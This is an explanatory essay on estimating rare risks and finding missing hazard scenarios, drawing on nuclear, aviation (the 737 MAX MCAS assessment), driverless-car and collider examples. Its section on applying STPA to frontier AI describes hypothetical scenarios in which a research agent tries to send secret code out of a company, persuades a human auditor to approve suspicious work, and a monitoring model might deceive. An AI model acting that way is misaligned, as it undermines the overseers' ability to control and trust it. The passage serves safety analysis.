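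One option is to design the rest of the system so that safety does not depend on one component having a very low failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini report that UK nuclear guidelines did not allow analysts to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure. Separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection.

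### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without exaggerating it. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify one, so most pick a convenient curve. When a test produces few or no failures, the arbitrary details of that curve can determine the answer.

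Zhao and colleagues ask only for statements that an assessor can defend. One is a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Another is a lower limit on the credible failure rate, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method reports the least favourable result that any of them gives.

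For *n* miles without a failure, the least favourable prior puts the whole of θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the rate *p* that the assessor wants to rule out. The confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p* is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The floor drops out of this formula and matters only when failures have occurred. Applied to Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, with a goal 100 times safer than human drivers, the formula gives these distances for 95% confidence:

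| Prior confidence that the cars meet the goal | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the system is safe enough needs almost as much incident-free driving as the rule of three requires, and a more sceptical assessor needs more. One who starts out 95% confident needs none, because they already have the confidence the driving was meant to establish.

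Any reduction in road testing from Bayesian statistics has to come from evidence gathered before the test, so two conclusions that appear to conflict are both right. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that the method could reduce testing to a feasible amount if confidence is already relatively high. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving on real roads.

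Zhao and colleagues suggest where to find that evidence. An assessor can start with the fraction of similar systems, verified in the same way, that proved free of safety faults after long use, then lower it to allow for doubts about the data. Simulated driving can add some confidence. So can a simple safety subsystem that only stops the car, because engineers may be able to build it without machine learning and verify it by conventional methods. If there are no similar systems and no part is simple enough to verify, θ has little support and the method helps little.

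### Precursors and component data

The steps leading to harm may happen often enough to count even when the harm itself is too rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that unloading arms like the ammonia plant's come loose about once in five years, and that the emergency valve has closed in all of 300 tests. By the rule of three, the valve's probability of failure is at most about one in 100. Both failures should then happen together at most about once in 500 years, although nobody has seen this happen.

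The estimate combines a precursor, the loose arm, with component data from the valve tests. It depends on the valve working as well in an accident as in a test. A truck that drives off while still connected might tear the arm loose and damage the valve at once. The multiplication would then be wrong for the same reason as with the three versions of a program. An assessor should look for such shared causes before multiplying.

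The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied precursors since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts take an event at a reactor, such as a loss of outside power while a backup generator is under repair, and enter it into a risk model of that plant. They calculate the probability that the event would have led to reactor core damage. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

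One significant precursor was a cavity that workers found in 2002 in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Boric acid had eaten through the thick steel, and only a thin inner lining still held the pressure. The core was undamaged, so a log of core accidents would not have included this event.

The commission's probabilities come from a risk model, so they cannot independently confirm that model. If the model lacks a path from the event to core damage, the calculated probability will be too low. Precursors test a threat model better when analysts compare what happened with what the model had predicted. The comparison can show that an estimate is wrong, for example because arms come loose ten times as often as estimated, or that a precursor started along a path missing from the model.

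Component data have a similar limitation. Littlewood and Strigini say that calculating a system's reliability from its parts has worked well as a design aid for mechanical and electronic equipment. But the calculation usually relies on the designer's plan for how the parts interact, so it misses mistakes in that plan. For example, testing the valve a thousand times will not show that the engineers fitted it on the wrong side of the arm.

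### When another system's record fits

When a system has no incident record, using the records of similar systems in its place can be misleading. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the sample of earlier systems may be too small, or that the new system may differ from all of them in some important respect.

If a development method has produced *n* successful products in *n* attempts, and the observer began with no view of its success rate, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. That is far too high when success means at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

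The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software. They ask whether building an automatic landing system for an aircraft is similar to building a system that carries out the pilot's control movements, and if so, how similar. The history of mechanical equipment is easier to use, but strengthening one part of a structure can shift strain to a part not designed for it.

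Even without a general measure, an assessor can compare the features the scenario depends on. Records of another plant's unloading arms are useful if the arms fail by the same mechanism, carry similar loads and get the same maintenance. The comparison may have to be narrow. Salako and Muhammad's example uses only data from one software version on dry urban roads by day, at signalled intersections, within one band of speeds. They keep even the neighbouring speed band separate.

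A stronger check is to use the borrowed record to predict something that happens often in the new system, then test the prediction. Waymo's results from Atlanta allow such a check. According to Alvarez, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers across all its cities. The reduction in Atlanta was 94%, which suggests, on the company's own data, that the benefit carried over to unfamiliar roads. Fatal crashes may have different causes, so this result does not establish the same for them.

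### Earlier AI models and attacks that have not happened

AI developers face this problem with each release. Millions of people may have used the previous model without causing a disaster, but Zhao and colleagues would treat even a thoroughly retrained component of a driverless car as having a new failure rate. Salako and Muhammad mention methods for applying a clean record to a changed system, which assume that the change is an improvement. That assumption may be reasonable for an update that makes a car brake sooner, but improving an AI model's abilities can make its misuse more dangerous.

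Suppose 20 people tried to make a pathogen with the earlier model's help, and all of them failed at a laboratory step that the model explained badly. Their failures are weak evidence that people would also fail with a new model that explains the step well. The earlier record may still help estimate how many people try, or how often monitoring catches them, though both could change once people learn the new model is more useful.

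The number of conversations also greatly overstates the exposure. For this scenario, *n* is the number of serious attempts, which developers seldom know. If there were only ten and all failed, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is 26%, regardless of how many other conversations the model had. (The rule of three gives 30%, which is slightly too high for so few trials.)

Data on harm from AI are scarce, but Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk from biological weapons. They do not calculate the bound, but the rule of three gives a rough figure. AI chatbots have been widely available for almost four years. If no AI-assisted biological attack occurred in that time, the 95% upper bound is about three attacks every four years. This assumes that the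 rate stayed constant while the models became more capable. For a model released six months ago, the same calculation gives a bound of six attacks a year.

A longer record from before such models existed can set an upper bound on the baseline, the risk without AI, which Murray and colleagues estimate before adding the effect of a model. Thirty years without an attack of a given kind would put the baseline below about one attack every ten years. If a model then made attacks five times as frequent, the bound would rise to one every two years. The factor of five would have to come from other evidence, such as tests of how much a model helps people with biological tasks.

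Even a weak bound can refute an alarming threat model. A model that implies ten AI-assisted biological attacks a year does not fit four years with none recorded, unless most attacks go unnoticed. Murray and colleagues value numerical predictions partly because reviewers know they should re-examine a risk model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures do not change. But we would expect four years with no recorded attacks whether a threat model puts the risk at one attack in 50 years or one in 5,000.

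## Checking whether scenarios are missing

Incidents sometimes reveal a scenario that nobody had listed. Without an incident record, analysts have to search for missing scenarios. Engineers have developed several systematic methods for doing this, each better at finding some kinds of scenario than others.

### Four ways to search

Suppose an operator at the ammonia plant connects the unloading arm to a truck and starts a pump. If a detector senses gas, a controller closes an emergency valve between the pump and the arm. The operator can also close the valve with a button, and can switch the controller off for maintenance.

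In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the components and the ways each one can fail, then traces what each failure would do to the rest of the station. For example, if the detector stops working, the controller gets no signal and the valve stays open until the operator notices the leak. FMEA covers single failures well, but checking combinations quickly becomes impractical, since 100 possible failures make 4,950 pairs. The analyst also has to know what each failure will affect. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*).

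An analyst who draws a fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event, such as ammonia escaping for more than a minute. The analyst asks what would cause that event, then what would cause each of those causes, and so on:

long release = arm comes loose AND valve stays open

valve stays open = valve sticks OR no signal to close

no signal to close = detector fails AND operator does not press the button

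This tree contains two routes to a long release: the arm comes loose and the valve sticks, or the arm comes loose, the detector fails and the operator does nothing. Fault trees handle combinations well, but the analyst needs a new tree for each unwanted event, and the tree omits any cause that nobody thinks of. Analysts can also overlook a cause that several branches share. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together.

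In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team divides the plant into sections and states what should happen in each. The team then combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with properties such as flow and pressure. For "reverse flow" in the unloading arm, the team asks whether ammonia could run back from the tank, what would cause that, and what would stop it. But a HAZOP team looks for departures from the intended design, so it can miss a danger in the design itself. It may also miss a truck that drives off while connected, because the truck's movement is not a property of the flow in the pipe.

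Thomas, in *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop*, groups these three methods as traditional techniques. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes STPA, the interaction-focused method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, as an attempt to fill the gaps they leave. The analysts first name the losses and hazards, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Next, they consider four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. For the action "close the valve", these might be:

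| Way of being unsafe | Example at the unloading station |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | Gas escapes and the controller does not close the valve |
| The action itself causes a hazard | The valve closes while the pump is running, and the pressure bursts a pipe |
| Wrong time or order | The valve closes after the gas has already left the site |
| Wrong duration | The valve reopens before the operator has secured the arm |

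Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. For example, false alarms might keep interrupting deliveries, so an operator switches the controller off and the next shift assumes it is on. If the arm then comes loose, the valve stays open, even though the arm is the only component that has failed. The fault tree had no branch for this, although the description of the station mentioned the switch.

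STPA analysts can still miss scenarios involving people or things they left off the diagram. Slovic and colleagues report that dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, so average yearly damage rose. An analyst who drew only the dam, its gates and its operators would have had no reason to ask where people would build.

### How well people notice omissions

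People find it hard to imagine events they have not experienced. In a 1962 study quoted by Slovic and colleagues, Robert Kates observed that people on flood plains seemed to treat the largest recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice gaps in a list of causes. Students saw a fault tree for a car that fails to start and estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. If they had allowed for the missing causes, they would have moved those causes' share to "all other problems". The researchers calculated the expected share from the answers of people who saw the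 full tree. They repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Branches removed | Expected share for "other" | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% to "other", so the first group moved only about a sixth of the missing share into "other". The mechanics moved about two fifths. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh given these figures, though the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

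The instructions had warned participants that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility, but this general warning was not enough. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged that cars fail to start less often overall. An omission can therefore make the whole system look safer, and an "other" category of the kind Kaplan and Garrick proposed may be too small to correct for it.

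Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate how much a fault tree leaves out. People might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that the tree is complete. The results suggested that failing to think of causes was a broad problem, and that uncertainty about the branches made it worse in some cases. This suggests that reviewers should write their own list of scenarios before they see the analysts' list.

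The participants in the car experiments were estimating shares, however, and had not been asked to search for gaps. Reviewers with that task might do better, and an assessor can test this. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a risk model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. An assessor could likewise delete some known scenarios from a copy of the threat model and count how many the reviewers put back. Reviewers who miss most of the deleted scenarios have probably missed others too.

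Researchers can also measure what analysts miss when they build a list themselves. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen studied STRIDE, a Microsoft method for finding threats to software. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They had 57 final-year master's students in computer science use STRIDE and counted the valid threats the students found per hour, the incorrect threats they listed and the threats they overlooked.

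*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes these measures as productivity, precision and recall. Precision is the share of listed threats that are real, and recall is the share of real threats that are listed. In an invented example, a system has 30 threats and a student lists 12, of which nine are real, so precision is 75% and recall is 30%. A reviewer can check precision from the student's list alone, but needs a reference list of the real threats to calculate recall. Researchers can prepare a reference list for an exercise, but someone assessing a new system has only the lists people have produced so far.

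### Estimating what two teams both missed

An assessor with no reference list can estimate how many scenarios are missing by comparing the lists of two teams that searched separately. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Ecologists catch some of the fish in a lake, mark and release them, then count how many fish in a second catch carry a mark.

Suppose one team finds 20 scenarios, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of the scenarios that exist. If its 15 scenarios are half of the total, the total is 30:

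N ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different scenarios, so about five remain unfound.

The estimate depends heavily on how the assessor matches the two lists. One team might write "arm fails" where the other has separate entries for a worn joint and a truck driving off. Counting eight matches instead of 10 would raise the estimated total to 37.5, with about 10 scenarios unfound. Counting 12 would lower it to 25, with two unfound.

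The calculation also assumes that the teams find scenarios independently. Teams with the same training tend to find the same obvious scenarios and overlook the same obscure ones. Their lists then overlap more, which makes the estimated total too low.

For example, suppose a system has 100 scenarios, of which 50 are easy to find and 50 are hard. Each team finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which makes 45 scenarios per team. On average, both teams find 32 of the easy scenarios (50 × 0.8 × 0.8) and half of one hard scenario (50 × 0.1 × 0.1), so the estimate is:

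N ≈ (45 × 45) / 32.5 ≈ 62

The two teams have found about 57 different scenarios between them, so the assessor would estimate a total of 62 and conclude that about five are missing. In fact, more than 42 are missing. The estimate would still be 62 if there were another 500 scenarios that neither team could have thought of.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on the equipment and the other on the staff, their lists will overlap very little. But when the teams have similar backgrounds, the assessor should treat the estimate as a minimum. If many scenarios appear to be missing, the teams should keep looking, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that few are missing.

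The assessor can make the teams more independent by choosing people from different professions, giving them different methods and keeping their lists separate until both teams have finished. Using the same AI model for both lists would make them less independent, because two runs of one model share all their training. Mylius expects language models to do more hazard analysis, but cites a study by Graydon and Lehman, who concluded that using them to write safety arguments should be considered experimental until research shows it is valid.

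### Dividing up the threats from AI

People who model the risks of AI often begin by dividing possible threats into categories. Murray and colleagues classify cyberattacks by actor, target and method. They sort actors into five levels of skill, from amateur hackers to the most capable states. They take targets from official US and UK lists of critical infrastructure, and methods from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Combining the three gives 560 possible scenarios.

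There are too many possible combinations to model, so Murray and colleagues remove those that are rare or unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites. They favour scenarios that have been common in the past but add some new elements for variety. They also ensure the final set covers three ways AI can help an attacker: making difficult attacks possible, increasing the number of attacks, and enabling new kinds of attack. Cybersecurity experts check the choices.

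Unlike a brainstorming session, listing all 560 combinations lets a reviewer ask why the modellers dropped any one of them. But the reviewer will not see a gap if a category lacks an entry. For example, an employee who already has the passwords does not fit easily on a scale of hacking skill, so the modellers might leave that kind of actor out. Each of the five skill levels accounts for 112 combinations, so leaving out one kind of actor would remove 112 scenarios.

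The reasons for dropping a scenario can also go out of date. Amateurs may leave defence sites alone because they lack the skill to attack them, but an AI model might give them that skill. Dropping the scenario because amateurs lack the skill assumes the model won't provide it, when the assessment is partly meant to find out whether it will.

After choosing the scenarios, modellers must decide how finely to divide each one into steps. Murray and colleagues keep dividing until an expert can estimate every step and the steps cover all the ways AI could affect the scenario. They stop earlier if choosing particular sub-steps would cause more error than asking about the step as a whole. An expert estimating whether a state could break into a network may draw on knowledge of many routes, while a detailed model includes only the routes someone wrote down.

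The car experiments suggest that people who have just seen an incomplete list tend to underestimate what it leaves out, so it may be better to ask experts to estimate the whole step before showing them its parts. If their estimate for the whole step is much higher than the one built from its parts, the model may be missing a route.

Even careful threat models cover only some of the possible threats. Touzet and colleagues found that published scenarios for AI tend to deal with one area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the path from hazard to harm. Murray and colleagues warn that another group's more systematic method could instead produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

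### Applying STPA to frontier AI

The safety policies of leading AI companies mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasts as ways to identify hazards. Mylius found that none of the companies described a systematic method, and tried STPA on an example that other researchers had already analysed. In the example, a company lets an AI agent help with its research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The company's safeguards include other AI models that monitor the agent's work and a human auditor who inspects suspicious results. The earlier researchers had sketched a safety case for preventing the agent from sending secret code out of the company.

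Mylius listed six possible losses and used a threat model with 18 hazards, then focused on one loss and one hazard. Mylius next drew a diagram of the people, AI models and software involved, examined each control action for the four kinds of unsafe behaviour, and worked out example scenarios for four of the unsafe actions.

In one scenario, staff detect an attempt to steal code but delay shutting the agent down because they are under pressure to finish important research. The security team lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. In another, the software sends a command to erase the agent's memory, but a bug stops the erasure from finishing and nothing checks whether it worked. In a third, the agent persuades the human auditor to approve work the auditor would otherwise have found suspicious.

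A test of the agent's abilities alone would not reveal the conflict between the security team and the research managers. Mylius concludes that STPA can help find causes that an unstructured search may miss, and suggests using it to check the coverage of existing safety cases. But the study is weak evidence of how much STPA adds. The original safety case was only a sketch and was not meant to be complete. Mylius did not have a second group analyse the same case with another method, and accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

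The analysis also depended on Mylius's initial choices. It took its hazards from an existing threat model, so it did not test whether that model lacked a hazard. It left out the company's work before deployment and assumed that one of the monitoring models was incapable of deception. An assessor who doubted that assumption would need to add deception by that monitor to the list of possible causes.

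Other researchers have applied STPA to narrower AI systems and to the process of developing AI. There is also some evidence that it is useful for ordinary software. Mylius describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers used STPA part-time for five months and found defects in a service. Google judged that finding them at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small amount of work, but it does not show how many defects the engineers missed or whether another method would have found the same ones.

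### Deciding when to stop

Analysts can show that they have covered everything on a list or diagram, but not that the list or diagram includes everything that matters in the real world. For example, an FMEA team can show that it considered every component on the parts list, and an STPA team with ten control actions can show that it answered all 40 questions about them, but either team could still have missed something that was never listed or drawn.

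The analysts may not need to find every scenario, because a missing one matters only if it could change the decision. Mylius suggests that a company that has already identified a few hazards of particular concern should concentrate its safety work on preventing those instead of trying for full coverage. This makes sense for deciding where to direct effort, but it assumes the company has identified the right hazards. If the decision is whether to release a system at all, one serious scenario outside those few could make it wrong.

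Before it starts searching, the team should set a rule for when to stop. For example, the search might end once analysts have examined every control action, two teams have searched separately, and a set number of outsiders have suggested scenarios without adding a serious one. Without a rule, the team may stop because it has run out of time or ideas and then call the result complete. A written rule also lets a reviewer check whether the team followed it and argue that it was too lenient.

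When outsiders suggest no new scenarios, the rule of three gives a rough upper bound on the chance that the next suggestion will be new. If they suggest 30 scenarios and all are already on the list, the 95% upper bound is about 10%. This assumes that the outsiders work separately and that the team fixed the number of suggestions in advance. If the team kept asking until it had 30 in a row with nothing new, it would be more likely to get that run by luck. The bound also applies only to suggestions from similar people. Thirty chemical engineers may have nothing to add to the ammonia plant's threat model, but a truck driver might point out that someone could drive off with the loading arm still attached.

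The team should record which scenarios it dropped and why, so that it knows when to reconsider them. For example, if it excluded attacks by amateurs because they lacked the skill, it should reconsider them when a new AI model makes the attacks easier.

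## Testing the assumptions that the design rests on

Before the ammonia plant starts up, drawings show how the pipes connect and who can switch off the controller, and bench tests show how often the valve sticks. This design-level evidence can show that a step in a scenario is impossible or unlikely. Other steps depend on things the designers have only assumed.

Suppose each truck carries 20 tonnes of ammonia. No failure of the unloading arm can release more than that from a truck. The valve can stick, but tests show that it rarely does. But if the detector fails, the design relies on an operator to notice the leak and press a button, and the drawings don't show whether the operator will.

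Claims that something is impossible often rest on assumptions too. If ammonia can flow back from the storage tank through the arm, a leak could release far more than one truckload. The engineers might fit a one-way valve, but the 20-tonne limit would then hold only while that valve worked.

Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 guidance on assessing aircraft systems, engineers must normally assume that any single part can fail. They may rule out a failure only if any knowledgeable and experienced person would be certain that it would not happen. They may not make that case with a probability calculation, such as multiplying the failure rates of twelve bolts to get 10⁻⁷².

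### An assumption register

An assumption register is a table of everything the analysts have taken for granted. For each assumption, they record which steps depend on it, what test could refute it, and how the conclusion would change if it were false. Part of the register for the unloading station might look like this:

| Assumption | What depends on it | Test that could refute it | If it is false |
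|---|---|---|---|
| The operator presses the button within a minute of a leak | Closing the valve when the detector has failed | Stage a harmless leak, unannounced, during a busy shift | The station needs a second detector |
| Nobody leaves the controller switched off | Automatic closing of the valve | Inspect the switch at random times for a month | A loose arm alone can cause a long release |
| Ammonia cannot flow back from the tank | The 20-tonne limit on a release | Apply reverse pressure to the pipe, using a harmless gas | The danger zone may extend well beyond the village |

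A test is useful only if a false assumption would probably fail it. Asking operators whether they would press the button is a poor test, because nearly all of them would say yes. An announced drill is better, but it still gives them time to prepare.

Working out what happens if an assumption is false helps analysts decide which ones to test first. The aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is itself partly based on an assumption. The FAA traces it to British officials who worked on the Concorde airliner in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. Analysing all the hazards together was impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of the allowed risk:

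(10⁻⁶ × 10%) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

If an aircraft had 300 such failures, and each just met the target, together they would cause three times as many accidents as the officials intended. That matters, but risk analysts' estimates often differ by much more than a factor of three.

Some assumptions cannot be tested before a system operates. For these, the FAA tells manufacturers to add caution to the analysis or the design, or to show that the conclusion barely depends on the assumption. For example, if the ammonia plant would stay within its safety limit even when the operator took five minutes to close the valve, the analysts would need to show only that the operator takes less than five minutes, which is easier than establishing the exact time. The FAA also lets manufacturers collect the missing data in service and relax the added caution later.

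### How quickly would the pilots react?

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too steep, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but a high reading from either one was enough to trigger MCAS.

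False sensor readings triggered MCAS shortly after take-off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate when it should not. Its engineers classed this hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that classification in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the fault and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls and would follow memorised procedures. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

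Boeing used a flight simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the stabilizer. Its engineers moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and could feel the control column getting heavier. The engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, because Boeing wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever its cause.

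On the accident flights, however, the faulty sensor not only triggered MCAS but also activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to find the right procedure from several possibilities. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect their response. Boeing's test could have revealed that pilots were unable to counter a moving stabilizer in an otherwise quiet cockpit, but a sensor failure would set off other alerts at the same time.

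The assumption held for some crews but not others, and a safety assessment has to allow for both. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, different pilots faced the same fault. After several automatic movements of the stabilizer, they noticed what was happening, and the captain cut power to its motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and landed safely. The next crew countered more than 20 automatic movements over six minutes before losing control.

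An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, looked into the timing. According to the JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the assessment assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognise the fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move:

0.27° per second × 4 seconds = 1.08°

The assessment treated this as easy to overcome. If the pilot took ten seconds to respond, the stabilizer would move 2.7 degrees at the same rate. On the accident flights, the first automatic movement lasted nine or ten seconds.

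The panel found no studies supporting the four-second figure. It came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and deliberately wait before responding, to allow for the time other pilots would need. Manufacturers seem to have treated this waiting time as a prediction of how airline pilots would behave. The three-second part dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected something to go wrong.

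Boeing also had its own contrary evidence. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS in a simulator, and called the condition "catastrophic". CBS News reports that the test dated from 2012 and that six internal reports mentioned the result, but nobody told the FAA. One slow response doesn't establish how long pilots usually take, but it was a reason to run more trials, especially since most airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

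An assumption register would have recorded that pilots correct an unwanted MCAS movement within four seconds, and that the "major" classification depends on it. A suitable test would have been to feed a false sensor reading into a simulator flown by ordinary airline pilots who had not been warned. If the assumption proved false, the failure might be catastrophic. FAA rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so Boeing would then have had to change a design that could act on one bad sensor.

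### What the change to MCAS did to older assumptions

The 737 MAX had the same sensors as the previous generation of 737s. Certification of a modified aircraft concentrates on the parts that have changed and the parts those changes affect, so the sensors attracted little attention. According to the JATR, Boeing carried over its assumptions about how crews would respond to a false reading without formally validating them. Those assumptions mattered much more on the MAX, because a false reading could now trigger MCAS, software that the older aircraft did not have.

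Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds during development. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the software after the high-speed-only version. The NTSB reports that Boeing repeated its simulator assessment in 2016 and left the hazard's classification unchanged, but repeating a test helps little if it leaves out the same alerts.

Boeing also used the assumption about pilots to conclude that repeated MCAS movements were no worse than a single one, since pilots would return the stabilizer to its proper position each time. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the captain only partly reversed the first movement before MCAS acted again. When one assumption supports several conclusions, the register should list them all, because they will all fail if the assumption is wrong.

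Another analysis covered a worse case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing already considered that combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS or evaluate a single false reading separately. The panel recommended that the FAA stop accepting an analysis of the worst case as a substitute for analyzing less severe ones. A slightly less severe scenario may be more likely because it needs only one failure instead of two.

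The FAA has since issued a new rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), with new guidance that addresses the crew's role. Under this guidance, a manufacturer that relies on pilots to correct a fault should verify that the aircraft gives the right indications, that pilots will recognise them, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. It should consult pilots and specialists in human behaviour, and consider what would happen if the crew acted wrongly or did nothing. If pilots cannot manage the task, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

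This would probably have exposed the weakness in Boeing's assessment, but the guidance still treats crew actions as yes-or-no. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew acts correctly. It can therefore count a response as certain even if a few crews would fail to carry it out.

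Some of the supporting methods are very recent. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* says the agency now looks more closely at manufacturers' assumptions about pilot response times. Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reported that the agency aimed to issue, by the end of 2025, revised guidance on how to determine those times. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) published a method for predicting crew errors in December 2024. A year later, GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* noted that existing guidance lacked detailed criteria for choosing a representative set of pilots. Without them, a manufacturer could run the right simulation with unusually able pilots and again conclude that the fault is easy to handle.

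### Why physicists trusted the collider

The physicists who built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva also had to defend the safety of a machine that had never run. It would collide protons at higher energies than any earlier collider, and critics feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would fall into the Earth and slowly consume it. Running the machine was not an acceptable way to find out whether the critics were right.

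The physicists pointed out that nature had been running a similar experiment for billions of years. Their argument has four premises:

1. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth and the stars, and some of these collisions are more energetic than those in the LHC.
2. What a collision can create depends on the particles and the energy involved, regardless of whether it happens inside a machine.
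3. If such collisions created dangerous black holes, they would have destroyed the Earth or the stars.
4. The Earth and the stars are still there.

Physicists can check the energy comparison with a short calculation. When a moving proton hits one at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, so a cosmic ray needs far more energy than a proton in the collider, where two beams meet head-on. To match an LHC collision of 14 trillion electronvolts, it needs about:

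(14 × 10¹²)² / (2 × 0.94 × 10⁹) ≈ 10¹⁷ electronvolts

The denominator is twice the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. Astronomers have detected cosmic rays about a thousand times more energetic than the result of this calculation. John Ellis and other physicists at CERN, which runs the LHC, estimated in a 2008 safety review that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes of collisions on Earth.

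By the rule of three, 100,000 programmes without a disaster would put the risk from one more below about one in 33,000. But if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to record it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised this problem in 2005. It doesn't affect evidence from stars, because astronomers on Earth could notice stars elsewhere disappearing.

There is also a physical objection to using the Earth's survival as evidence. The debris from a cosmic-ray collision keeps moving at close to the speed of light, so an uncharged black hole produced this way might pass through the planet in less than a twentieth of a second. The LHC's beams have equal and opposite momentum, so some black holes produced there might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The Earth could therefore have survived billions of years of cosmic rays and still be vulnerable to the LHC.

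Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this objection in 2008 by looking at much denser stars. A white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball about the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser. They calculated that such stars would stop even fast, uncharged black holes. Once stopped, any black hole that could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth would destroy the star long before the star reached the ages astronomers observe. Black holes that grew more slowly would not endanger the Earth during the Sun's remaining lifetime.

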